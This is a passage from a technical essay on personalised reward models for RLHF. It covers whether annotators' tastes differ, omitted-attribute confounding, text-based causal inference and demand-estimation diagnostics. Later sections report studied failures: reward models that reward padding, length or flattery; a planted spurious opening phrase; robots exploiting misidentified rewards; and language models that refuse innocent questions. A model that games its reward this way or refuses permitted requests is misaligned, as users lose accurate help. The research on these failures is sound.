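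On Community Alignment, the pretrained Skywork model predicted 64% of the held-out choices. The full model, which was trained on the annotators' choices, reached 67%, but the gain came entirely from the shared weights. The full model's accuracy was 0.0007 lower than that of the version without personal deviations, a difference of about six choices on a test set of 9,010 comparisons. The standard deviation of this difference over repeated fits was 0.0019, which doesn't include the uncertainty from having sampled these particular 200 people.

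The corrected version of LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones. It had memorized its annotators' choices instead of learning tastes that carried over to new pairs.

The model penalizes large personal deviations, which could have suppressed them, but removing the penalty still gave a difference of −0.0012. Personal weights also did not help the 141 annotators with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250.

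They also tried adapting the model to new people. They learned the features and shared weights from 140 annotators, froze both, and fitted only a personal deviation for each of the other 60.

| Comparisons from each new annotator | Shared weights only | With a personal deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
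| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

The personal deviation never helped, and with five or ten comparisons it mostly fitted noise. The pretrained model scored 63.8% on the same new annotators, so the shared weights worked as well for them as for the annotators who had supplied the data. This experiment is not fully independent of the earlier one, because the model could represent differences among the new annotators only along directions it had learned from the first 140, and personal weights had not helped with those either.

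On PRISM, too, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else. A separate fit of the shared weights reached 63.3% there, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained model.

The shared direction also depends on the dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in the Community Alignment test set, less than the pretrained model's 63.6%. The direction fitted to Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5%. The shared weights may therefore describe a dataset's prompts, responses and instructions as much as its annotators' tastes.

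### Controls with known differences in taste

Eldagla and colleagues ran the method on data in which they knew tastes differed, because a method that can't detect differences in taste would give the same null result.

They first invented 60 annotators who each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. A language model wrote 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, with some responses strong and others weak in each concept. All the invented annotators chose from the same responses, and on 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two of them had opposite preferences. Without this overlap, a single reward function could have done well just by recognizing which annotator a response was written for.

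In one run with invented annotators, a shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each annotator's own direction predicted 91%. Across four runs, an annotator's own direction beat another annotator's by an average of 40 points, compared with about zero on the two real datasets. The method predicted the invented annotators' choices well, but it matched only about half of these annotators to the right set of tastes.

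The other control used the real PRISM embeddings. For each pair, the researchers took the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses and replaced its component along a chosen direction with an artificial preference. This preference pointed one way for half the participants and the opposite way for the other half. With about 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial preference to 83% with it. The method assigned 99% of participants to the correct half.

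The artificial preference was very strong, at half the median length of the difference between two embeddings. If such a difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 numbers, only about 1/64 of its length would lie along any particular direction, so the added preference would be about 32 times the usual amount in that direction. Real embeddings are less even, so this is only a rough guide to the scale. The only other strength in the published results was eight times larger. The annotators in both controls also never chose against their taste by accident.

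### Explanations for the null result

The simplest explanation is that the annotators' stable tastes differ little, at least over the responses they saw. The controls make this more plausible by ruling out large, opposite tastes along a single direction in the embedding. For example, if half the participants in PRISM had felt as strongly about formality as they did about the artificial attribute, and the other half had felt the opposite, the method would have found the difference.

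Moderate differences in taste are harder to rule out. Suppose that the utility difference in a pair is the sum of a shared part, a personal part and noise, each normally distributed, and that the shared part alone predicts 67% of choices. If the personal part had the same variance as the shared part, a model given everyone's exact tastes would predict 76% of choices. If the personal part had a quarter of the shared part's variance, the model would predict 69%, and if it had a tenth, 68%. A model that has to estimate tastes from a few noisy choices gains less.

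The share of the variance in taste that a model can capture depends on the number of comparisons each person makes. When two responses differ by one unit of an attribute and the choice is fairly even, the standard error of a person's weight on that attribute after n comparisons is about 2/√n. If people's weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, a typical person's rate of choosing the response with more of the attribute differs from the average by 7 percentage points. In that case, the standard error after 15 comparisons is 0.52, and the best estimates capture a quarter of the variance in taste. After 135 comparisons, roughly what the median annotator in the Community Alignment sample contributed to training, the standard error is 0.17 and the best estimates capture three quarters of the variance.

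Too little data per person is therefore a good explanation for the result on PRISM but a weaker one for Community Alignment, where even the annotators with the most comparisons gained nothing. These figures are for a model that has already identified the attribute people differ over, and finding it among the embedding's 4,096 dimensions takes more data.

People may also differ over attributes that the embedding does not represent in a usable form. The method can only detect tastes that correspond to directions in the embedding. For example, someone might want long answers to technical questions and short answers to personal ones, and no single direction would represent this unless the network had already combined length with the type of question. The controls cannot test whether the method misses such tastes, because the researchers built both controls from directions in the same embedding.

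This explanation is more plausible because Skywork was trained to give each response one score, which would have done little to preserve an attribute that half of people like and half dislike. Barreto and colleagues found evidence of this problem with simulated people. When they trained the network on pooled choices and then fitted personal weights to its features, it was no more accurate than the pooled model. Personal weights helped only when the network had learned its features from choices labelled by annotator.

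But frozen features can't be the only reason for the small gains on PRISM. Lee and colleagues trained their whole network together with the personal weights and gained less than two points over a pooled model. *PRISM-X* also adjusted the language model during personalized training and found only marginal gains. Neither study used Community Alignment, which has more comparisons per person.

Finally, the shared weights may have captured differences in taste through the prompts, as a single reward could with the doctors and patients. Neither control tests for this, because the invented annotators all judged responses to the same prompts, and the researchers assigned the artificial preferences in PRISM regardless of what people had asked.

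## Tests and corrections for missing or misrepresented features

Personal weights barely improved predictions in PRISM and Community Alignment. Either the annotators had similar tastes, or the models' features missed the attributes the annotators disagreed about. More labels of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. To find out, a developer can edit the responses, replace unnamed features with named ones, or look for patterns in the model's errors.

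### Editing one attribute at a time

To test whether annotators care about caveats, a developer can take many responses and write a second version of each that differs only in having one more unit of caveats. The developer then assigns the pairs to annotators at random and asks them to choose between the two versions. If an annotator picks the version with more caveats in a share p of pairs, the estimated weight on caveats is log(p / (1 − p)). A share of 88% gives a weight of 2, as in group C. With 20 pairs, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.7, which is small enough to tell group C from group D but not to rank the members of group C.

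The table shows how the groups from the earlier examples would react to two kinds of edit.

| Group | Weight in a model with only length | Reaction to one more unit of length alone | Reaction to one more unit of the omitted attribute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | +2 (correctness) |
| B | −1 | 0 | +2 (correctness) |
| C | +1 | 0 | +2 (caveats) |
| D | −1 | 0 | −2 (caveats) |

Even if the developer doesn't know which attribute the model omits, the length edits show that nobody in these groups has a taste for length. To find that attribute, the developer has to guess what to edit next.

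The developer can also score both versions with the reward model. If extra caveats change what annotators choose but leave the predicted rewards the same, the features don't capture caveats.

Compiani and colleagues treat the link between their text features and people's choices as a correlation, which is enough for predicting the effect of a price change. If the product itself changes, they say, a researcher needs to know the causal effect of the features.

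### What else an edit changes

Adding a caveat makes a response longer, and a language model that adds one may also make the tone more formal. Fong and Grimmer (2023) analyse this problem for political texts in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*. An experimenter can randomly assign texts to readers, but can change an attribute only by changing the text, which may also change unmeasured attributes.

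Let Z be 1 if a text has the attribute of interest and 0 if it does not, let B stand for all the unmeasured attributes that affect readers, and let Y be a reader's response. Fong and Grimmer define the effect of the attribute as

Σ_b [E(Y | Z = 1, B = b) − E(Y | Z = 0, B = b)] × P(B = b)

This compares texts with and without the attribute that are otherwise alike, then averages the differences. The difference between readers' average responses to the two kinds of text gives the same answer if the unmeasured attributes have no effect or are independent of Z. Otherwise, that difference has omitted-variable bias, despite the random assignment.

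Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% had an unmeasured attribute that could have confounded the reported effect, and 97% used only one text per condition. Using one text is risky even if the edit changes only the intended attribute, because the effect can vary between texts. For example, a caveat that improves a medical answer may make a recipe worse.

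They recommend writing many versions of each text. In their experiment on support for protesters in Hong Kong, they used many vignettes, some of which mentioned earlier legal commitments by the United States. This let them measure other attributes of the vignettes afterwards and adjust for them. Mentioning the commitments substantially increased support both times they ran the experiment.

An imperfect edit can give the right average effect and still create false differences in taste. Suppose all annotators have a weight of 0.5 on caveats, but half have a weight of +1 on formality and the other half −1. Each edit adds one unit of caveats and, by accident, 0.8 units of formality. For the first half, the edit has an effect of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and they pick the edited version 79% of the time. For the second half, the effect is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and they pick it 43% of the time. The average effect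 is correct at 0.5, but the annotators seem to disagree about caveats.

One remedy is to have the language model rewrite both versions, with instructions to add caveats to one and none to the other. If both rewrites become more formal by 0.8 units, the formality cancels out, and everyone picks the version with caveats 62% of the time. This does not remove side effects of the caveats themselves, such as extra length. The developer can shorten other parts of some edited versions so that caveats and length no longer rise together.

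Researchers can also adjust for side effects statistically. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, have a language model generate texts or regenerate existing ones, then use the model's internal representation of each text to estimate the effect of an attribute. Because the representation comes from the model that produced the text, they don't have to learn one from readers' responses.

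The adjustment works only if some texts differ in the attribute of interest and are otherwise similar. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* that attributes of text often occur together, as when angry reviews use profane language. If every angry review in a dataset is profane, no adjustment can separate the effects of anger and profanity. A very detailed representation causes a similar problem because it may contain the attribute itself. For example, two responses with the same 4,096-number embedding will hardly ever differ in their caveats.

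### Features with names

Edits require a list of attributes to try. The simplest source is a rubric, a set of criteria such as accuracy and tone. A person or a language model scores every response on each criterion. The scores are fixed before anyone fits the weights, so training cannot rescale or mix them. But a rater who likes a response may give it high scores on every criterion, so the accuracy score will partly measure tone.

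A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest attributes that nobody thought to list. It is a network that approximates an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Eldagla and colleagues' SAE has 16,384 directions and uses 256 of them for any one text. Each direction is a feature. To name a feature, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) collects the texts that activate it and asks GPT-4o to describe what those texts have in common. One of its features seems to represent calculation and programming, and another represents ethical considerations such as privacy.

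*What's In My Human Feedback?* applies an SAE to preference data to find consistent differences between the two responses in a pair, such as emoji use. It distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference for emojis only if some pairs differ in emoji use, and annotators express that preference only if the difference helps predict their choices. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what a model could predict about the choices. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses a similar method, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what could be predicted about the choices in six datasets. One of these concepts was a preference for several paragraphs with headers.

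A short list of this kind may leave out the attributes people disagree about. Groups C and D together choose the response with more caveats half the time, so caveats do not help predict their pooled choices. A developer who wants to study differences in taste should select features by how well they predict each annotator's choices.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* also reports that Reddit users tended to prefer jokes and informality, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM tended to dislike them. These groups judged different texts, so the difference may come partly from the material, as it did for groups A and B. In Community Alignment, personal weights on features that seemed to be matters of taste improved predictions, whereas Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal weights on the same dataset. Fitting weights for a few named features takes less data per annotator than fitting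 them for directions in a large embedding, which may explain the different results.

Even with good names, interpreting the weights requires an assumption about everything the features leave out. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) assumes that the omitted parts of a text that affect readers are uncorrelated with the measured features. It allows individual readers to respond differently to two texts with the same features, as long as the average response is the same. These assumptions are enough to estimate average effects but not individual tastes. Across groups C and D, the average weight on caveats is zero, so leaving out caveats does not distort the average weight on length, but it still gives group C a false length weight of +1 and group D one of −1.

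### Concept directions and the model that wrote the examples

A researcher can also start with a named concept and find its direction, rather than searching for features and then naming them. For confidence, for example, the researcher has a language model write pairs of responses, one confident and one hesitant. The average difference between their embeddings is the concept direction. The researcher then calculates the cosine between this direction and the one along which an annotator's reward increases. A positive cosine suggests that the annotator likes confident responses.

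Eldagla and colleagues checked whether such directions depend on the language model that writes the examples. They gave two models the same instructions for six concepts and compared the resulting directions.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
| Repetition | −0.248 |
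| Average | 0.667 |

The two models' examples give partly opposite directions for repetition, although both sets looked correct when the researchers inspected them. An annotator could therefore appear to like repetition when measured with one model's examples and dislike it when measured with the other's. Perhaps one model responded to the instruction by repeating words and the other by repeating whole points, but this is a guess.

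A shortage of examples cannot explain the disagreement. When Eldagla and colleagues split one model's examples in half and calculated a direction from each half, the cosines between the two directions ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

These differences matter because the cosines researchers want to interpret are small. The direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to all annotators in Community Alignment had cosines of only about 0.03 to 0.08 with the concepts it matched better than chance. If a reward direction has a cosine of 0.05 with one model's direction for a concept, and the cosine between the two models' directions is 0.667, then the reward direction's cosine with the second model's direction could geometrically be anything from −0.71 to 0.78. In practice, the second set of examples left the order of the concepts unchanged, but the match with diversity was no longer better than chance.

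Concepts with different names can also have nearly the same direction in the embedding. In a library of eleven concepts, the directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a researcher could not use them to tell an annotator who cares about safety from one who cares about values.

Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the examples, or averaging the directions from several models. Editing responses tests more directly what a feature represents. If it represents repetition, its value should rise when someone makes a response more repetitive and stay about the same when they make it longer without adding repetition.

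### Two diagnostics from demand estimation

Economists can also test their features without knowing what each one represents. If a model's features have similar values for a thriller and a cookbook, the model will mispredict which books buyers switch to, and no choice of weights can remove the error. Christensen and Compiani use such errors in two diagnostics.

The first diagnostic tests whether the features are adequate. Choices depend on the features and tastes only through the composite parameter, which includes the average appeal of each product and the covariance between the utilities of each pair of products. An economist fits a mixed logit as usual, then calculates how much the log-likelihood would improve if each entry of the composite parameter could change slightly. Fitting the weights has already used up the improvements that weights can bring, so any that remain must come from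 changing the features. The statistic is

LM₁ = n S′ H⁻¹ S

where n is the number of choices, S is the list of average improvements per choice, and H is a matrix that measures how precisely the choices determine each entry. In large samples, LM₁ behaves like n times the squared distance between the fitted and true composite parameters.

Christensen and Compiani consider the features adequate if LM₁ is below log n times the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the composite parameter has entries. For 20 entries and the 9,265 participants in the book-choice experiment, this threshold would be 9.13 × 31.4, or about 287. The threshold is lenient because the features need only be good enough for the correction described below to work.

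The second diagnostic, LM₂, tests for a missing attribute by adding one to the model and checking whether people's weights on it are zero. A large value means that the features lack at least one attribute over which people differ. Christensen and Compiani set the threshold for a large value with a bootstrap, which simulates how much the statistic varies by chance.

Both tests were applied to four sets of features from the book reviews, using only participants' first choices. LM₂ rejected the two sets built from word counts. The two sets from sentence encoders passed both tests.

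### Correcting a prediction without better features

Christensen and Compiani also use the model's errors to correct its predictions. Suppose we want to predict how many buyers would switch from one book to another. The corrected prediction is

(1/n) Σ_i [k_i + c_i · (d_i − p_i)]

Here k_i is the original prediction for person i, and p_i lists the probability the model gave each book. The list d_i has a 1 for the book the person chose and zeros for the others, so d_i − p_i is the model's error. The weights c_i convert this error into a correction for the prediction. They are chosen so that small mistakes in the composite parameter cancel out.

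A model with one parameter shows how this correction works. Suppose the true weight on length is 1, but the model's weight is stuck at 0.8. When two responses differ by one unit of length, the model predicts that the longer one wins 69.0% of the time, but in the data it wins 73.1% of the time. We want to predict how often the longer one wins when the difference is two units. The model predicts 83.2%, while the true share is 88.1%. Near a weight of 0.8, a small increase in the weight raises the two-unit prediction 1.31 times as much as the one-unit prediction. We therefore multiply the observed error of 4.1 points by 1.31 and add the result to 83.2%, which gives 88.6%.

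The correction fails if the model starts too far from the truth. With a weight of 0.2, the same calculation turns a prediction of 59.9% into 95.1%, well above the true 88.1%.

This correction raised the share of correctly identified second choices in the book experiment from 40% (four of ten books) to 70%, where guessing would be right 11% of the time. The result was the same for both sets of sentence-encoder features.

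The simulations give stronger evidence. In the cereal simulation, the corrected method's 95% confidence intervals for switching between mushy cereals contained the true value 97% of the time when the features had the least error, but only 77% of the time when they had the most. When the features were perfect, the correction made the estimates slightly less precise.

The method rests on several conditions:

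- A limited set of products appears in a large number of choices.
- The features have the right number of dimensions, which LM₂ can check.
- The error in the composite parameter shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the data grow. With 10,000 choices, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, while ordinary sampling error is on the order of 0.01.
- The assumed distribution of tastes has the right shape.

Even when all these conditions hold, a developer can use the method to find out which response people would choose next if their favourite were unavailable, but not how much people differ in their taste for caveats.

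### Pairs of texts that appear only once

Preference data do not meet the first condition. In the book experiment, thousands of people chose among the same ten books, but in PRISM only one person judged each pair. Every new response adds entries to the composite parameter, so the number of unknowns grows with the number of labels.

The shared prompts in Community Alignment are not enough either. For four responses to one prompt, the composite parameter has three average differences in utility and six variances and covariances of those differences. The shares of people who chose each response give only three independent numbers, sometimes from as few as ten annotators. The book experiment had extra information because prices varied at random, but responses have no prices.

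A developer could instead build a small reference set by having several thousand annotators choose among different subsets of the same few dozen responses. Their choices would show which responses substitute for each other. The developer could then use the set to run the two diagnostics on an embedding. Failure would be a clear warning, but an embedding that passes might still not work on other texts.

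A developer can also test one candidate attribute that a rater can score in any response. Suppose a model has no feature for caveats and predicts 50% for every pair, and each annotator judges 20 pairs that differ by one unit of caveats. For each choice, the developer records +0.5 if the annotator picked the response with more caveats and −0.5 if not, then adds up each annotator's 20 numbers.

| Annotators | Average sum | Average squared sum |
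|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0 | 5 |
| All like caveats (weight +2) | 7.6 | 60 |
| Half like and half dislike them (weights +2 and −2) | 0 | 60 |

The average sum detects a shared taste for caveats, and the squared sum shows whether individual annotators consistently favor or disfavor them. The test combines errors from many different pairs, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice. However, if caveats always come with a formal tone, a disagreement about tone would produce the same numbers.

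### Splitting annotators and prompts

A model that learns its features and weights from the same choices can find features that fit chance patterns in the data. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, warn that this can also make an effect impossible to identify. If the features depend on readers' responses, what each feature measures depends on which readers happened to receive which texts. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the sample, developing the features on one part and estimating effects on the other.

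For a factorized reward model, the developer has to split both the annotators and the prompts:

1. Learn the features from the first half of the annotators on the first half of the prompts, then freeze them.
2. Fit weights for the other annotators on the first half of the prompts.
3. Test those annotators' weights on the second half of the prompts.

To find out where a model goes wrong, the developer compares its accuracy when only the annotators are new, when only the prompts are new, and when both are. If accuracy falls only for new annotators, the features probably suit the tastes of the annotators used in training. If it falls only for new prompts, the features probably depend on the training material. This comparison requires a crossed design. In PRISM, every new annotator also has new prompts, so the developer cannot separate the two effects.

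The developer should hold out whole prompts, as Eldagla and colleagues did for their invented annotators. If the same responses appear in both training and test pairs, a model can memorise which ones tend to win.

A random split of prompts will not reveal that groups A and B have the same tastes, because in both halves group A gets only maths problems and group B only factual questions. The developer has to fit each annotator's weights on one kind of prompt and test them on another.

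| What the model has learned | Test | Accuracy on familiar prompts | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A likes long responses | Group A judges factual questions | 73% | 27% |
| Clinical wording calls for technical detail, and everyday wording does not | Doctors ask in everyday language | 73% | 27% |

In the first row, the model has treated a difference in material as a difference in taste. In the second, it has attributed a real difference in taste to the prompts. In both cases, accuracy far below 50% is evidence of a systematic error, because weights that were only noisy would bring accuracy closer to 50%.

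Splitting the data does not expose an omitted attribute that behaves the same way in every part. In groups C and D, longer responses contain more caveats on all kinds of prompts, so false length weights predict new choices as well as old ones. The brackets that revealed the answer in LoRe's code had the same effect because they also appeared in the held-out comparisons.

A stable estimate can still be wrong. When Eldagla and colleagues repeated their fit with different training and test sets, the shared reward directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.86. The result therefore did not depend much on the split, but an omitted attribute could have affected all the fits alike.

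Splitting the sample in half also makes the standard errors of the fitted weights about 1.4 times as large, which is a serious loss when each annotator has made only 15 or 20 comparisons. If the developer changes the features after seeing the test results, the test data are no longer independent.

### Reward models that try to separate causes from correlates

Some methods try to remove misleading attributes during training. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a response's embedding into two parts. The causal part is meant to contain everything that determines human preferences, and the non-causal part everything else, such as length or flattery.

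Their training procedure has four components:

- A reward head predicts choices from the causal part only.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal part can carry, to discourage it from keeping anything unnecessary.
- A second head tries to predict the choices from the non-causal part, while the network learns to remove whatever makes those predictions possible.
- A decoder reconstructs the original embedding from both parts, so that the network cannot simply discard information.

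Unlike some earlier methods, the one from Yang and colleagues does not require the developer to name the misleading attribute in advance. They report that, in tests on mathematics and dialogue, their reward model was less sensitive to length and flattery than existing ones, and that language models trained with it performed better.

However, the training data contain only texts and choices, with no labels showing which attributes are causal. The method assumes that the real causes predict choices so well that their correlates add nothing. Suppose a developer trains it only on group A's maths problems. If the embedding represents correctness well, length is redundant and the information penalty can remove it. But if the embedding misses correctness, length is the best predictor available. The reward head then predicts choices best when length is in the causal part, and the second head's training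 pushes length out of the non-causal part.

The method also fits one reward for all annotators, so it can discard an attribute that people disagree about. In the pooled choices of groups C and D, caveats do not predict which response wins. The network can therefore put caveats in the non-causal part, even though they affect every annotator's choices.

A developer could give each annotator personal weights on the causal part and add the annotator's identity to the second head's inputs. Caveats would then predict choices, and training would move them into the causal part. But if the embedding doesn't capture correctness, the same change would keep length in the causal part for groups A and B, because the model can predict their choices from length once it has the annotator's identity.

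## When the confusion changes what a trained model does

A reward model that attributes group A's choices on maths problems to a taste for long responses predicts those choices exactly as well as a model that accounts for correctness. The mistake is harmless if a developer wants only those predictions, but it matters when the developer uses the model to train a language model, describe people or weigh one person's wishes against another's.

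### Where demand economists can stop

The composite parameter is enough to answer some questions. According to Christensen and Compiani, these include what equilibrium prices will be and how price changes affect consumers' welfare. Raising a thriller's price by a dollar doesn't change its other attributes. Their method does not cover changes in the hard-to-measure attributes themselves.

Compiani and colleagues set a similar limit. Their method suits an ordinary merger, but if the merged firms redesign their products, the researcher needs further assumptions about what the firms would do and how the embeddings relate to attributes that firms control. Even a price change can cause trouble if the features come from reviews. When some reviews praise a product as good value, a higher price may change the reviews and therefore the features.

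A reward model computes its features from the response text, which is what training changes, so a developer has no equivalent of a price to change while leaving the response alone. Predicting which of two existing responses an annotator will choose depends on the composite parameter, but writing a better response is more like redesigning a product than changing its price.

Economists also predict demand for new products. Compiani and colleagues allow this if the researcher can build the product's embedding from material available before the launch, such as a description or a cover. A developer can likewise compute the embedding of any new response. But publishers do not normally produce books to maximise the demand an economist's model predicts, whereas RLHF trains a language model to maximise the reward model's score. RLHF therefore favours responses that the reward model overrates.

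### What happens to length and correctness

Everyone in groups A and B has a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on length. The model's only feature is length, and it gives group A a weight of +1 and group B a weight of −1. The table compares its predictions with the groups' shared true preference.

| How the new response differs from the old one | True chance that people prefer it | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
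|---|---|---|---|
| One unit longer, half a unit more correct | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| One unit longer, half a unit less correct | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| One unit longer, no more correct | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| Same length, one unit more correct | 88% | 50% | 50% |

The reward model correctly predicts group A's preference in the first row and group B's in the second, the only kind of pair each group judged. In the third row it is wrong about both groups. A system personalised on these weights would pad its answers for group A and shorten them for group B, making neither group happier. The last row is arguably worse, because training would not reward the language model for becoming more accurate without changing length.

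How far the language model moves depends on the training. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial model, multiplied by a constant β. Shirali and colleagues give the standard solution:

probability after training ∝ initial probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the initial model responds to a maths problem with an ordinary answer 999 times in 1,000 and a padded one once. The padded answer is equally correct but four units longer. For a user in group A, the reward model scores it 4 units higher than the ordinary answer. Training with β = 0.5 multiplies the padded answer's odds by e⁸, or about 2,981, so it appears 75% of the time. With β = 1, it appears 5% of the time. Training on the true reward would leave it at one in 1,000. For group B, an answer four units too short would become just as common.

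The formula also shows when the false taste does no damage. Training on a reward that depends only on length changes how often each length appears, but not the proportion of right answers at a given length. So if the initial model's longer solutions to maths problems are more often correct, across every length that training might reach, group A gets better solutions. The benefit ends if longer solutions stop being more often correct, or if someone in group A asks a factual question.

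### Reward models that failed when behaviour changed

Learned rewards have failed this way in robotics. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a known reward to generate 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot behaviour. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train the robot.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
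|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the head, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head and beyond. On all three tasks, the reward model scored the failed behaviour above the successful behaviour, so the failures came from the reward model rather than the robot's training.

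Another test on the feeding task is closer to the case of an omitted attribute. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe everything that mattered, but only 4% of the time when Tien and colleagues removed the food from the model's inputs. The model put too much weight on the spoon's position and some on irrelevant joint movements, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information caused the failures by making the learned reward inaccurate.

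An attribute that the features capture only imprecisely can do similar harm. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates ratings that depend only on a response's content. The reward model is given a noisy measure of content and an exact measure of length. It gives length a weight of about 0.53, so padding a response raises its reward without improving it. For example, if content and length both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7, and the measure of content contains as much noise as signal, a linear regression gives length a weight of 0.46 and measured content a weight of 0.34, although the true weights are 0 and 1. Length gets weight because it helps predict the part of content that the noise obscures.

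In more recent work on language models, Yang and colleagues compared their reward model with a standard one and with GoalRM and InfoRM, which are also designed to learn better features. They used each reward model to train the same language model in mathematics. The table gives averages over five benchmarks that differ from the training data.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs of solutions | Language model's correct answers after training |
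|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | | 80.0% |
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 85.6% | 89.6% |

InfoRM was half a point less accurate than the standard model, but the language model trained on it scored 33 points lower in the share of answers it got right. On test problems like those used in training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the share of correct answers as training went on. The reward models competing with Yang and colleagues' own method also scored longer solutions lower, which Yang and colleagues think may have contributed. Because they were testing their own method against these models, the settings they chose may partly explain a failure as large as InfoRM's.

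They also planted a stand-in by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dataset of dialogues. If they did this independently for each response, the preferred response is the one with the opening in 94% of the pairs where only one has it. In the test pairs, they added the opening to 30% of both kinds, so it no longer indicated which response was preferred. The standard model's accuracy was 59.2%, down from 70.6% when trained and tested on clean data, while their own model lost only 1.7 points.

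*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a case where the confusion arose without anyone introducing it deliberately. Its language models were trained for different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness had most of the weight, models trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second reward model, kept out of training, penalised them. The problem did not arise on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was correct. A user who cares a great deal about harmlessness would therefore get refusals to innocent questions, which they may not want.

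In each of these experiments, the reward was the same for every annotator. The experiments show that a stand-in can predict choices well and still mislead training, but none measured what happens when a stand-in creates a false difference between people. The only evidence for that effect is the arithmetic in examples like groups A and B.

### Accuracy is a weak guide to the trained model

If small errors in the wrong place matter more than average accuracy, the usual tests will often rank reward models in the wrong order. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), two reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well, but training with the larger one produced notably better language models. Conversely, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly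 in how well they predicted preferences on 12 control tasks produced similar behaviour after training.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that its scores could identify poor reward models but were little use for comparing the rest. Training with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. But the language model performed significantly worse when its training prompts came from a different source than the reward model's. Groups A and B would have this problem if they exchanged questions.

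*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was a much worse guide to which reward model would train the better language model than accuracy on the prompts used for that training. For a personalised model, I would measure accuracy on prompts that the same user will ask, using responses from the language model after training.

### Fitting a new user from a few labels

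A developer with only a few labels from a new user must rely on what other people's choices suggested about tastes. If those choices came from groups A and B, the developer believes that half of all people like long responses and half like short ones. Suppose the new user judges five maths pairs and picks the longer response in four. The system now assigns a 95% probability to the user having a taste for long responses, although the user has no such taste. It will therefore give long answers to factual questions, even though the user would prefer the shorter one 73% of the time. A model that had found no differences in taste for length would have done better, even without any labels from this user.

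Hidden differences cause the opposite mistake. If poor features have made people look alike, the developer will treat an unusual user's first choices as noise. Suppose users' weights on some attribute average 0 and have a true standard deviation of 1, but the developer has estimated the standard deviation as 0.3. After ten comparisons between options that differ by one unit of the attribute, a user with a weight of 1 gets an estimate of about 0.18 on average. With the correct standard deviation, it would be about 0.71. More labels eventually overcome this error, and after 50 the two estimates are about 0.53 and 0.93. But more labels from the user do not help if the features omit the attribute altogether.

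If the model has instead learned to infer doctors' tastes from their wording, the developer sees no need to fit a personal weight until a new doctor asks a question in everyday language.

### Describing groups by their tastes

The claim that annotators in one country like longer answers than those in another is about tastes, and it can be false even when the model's predictions are accurate. Eldagla and colleagues interpret the shared weights in their model as preferences common to the population. Groups A and B have identical tastes, with the same weight of 2 on correctness. But if length were the only feature, they would have a shared weight of 0 and personal deviations of +1 and −1, and a reader would wrongly conclude that they have nothing in common.

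The conclusion can then affect people who never labelled anything. If a developer tells a chatbot to keep its answers short for users from group B's country, the instruction is based on the factual questions that some annotators happened to receive.

Hidden differences lead to false reports of agreement, as with the doctors and patients. A developer might cite such a report as evidence that one chatbot suits everyone. If the features barely capture an attribute, the report could hide a minority that feels strongly about that attribute.

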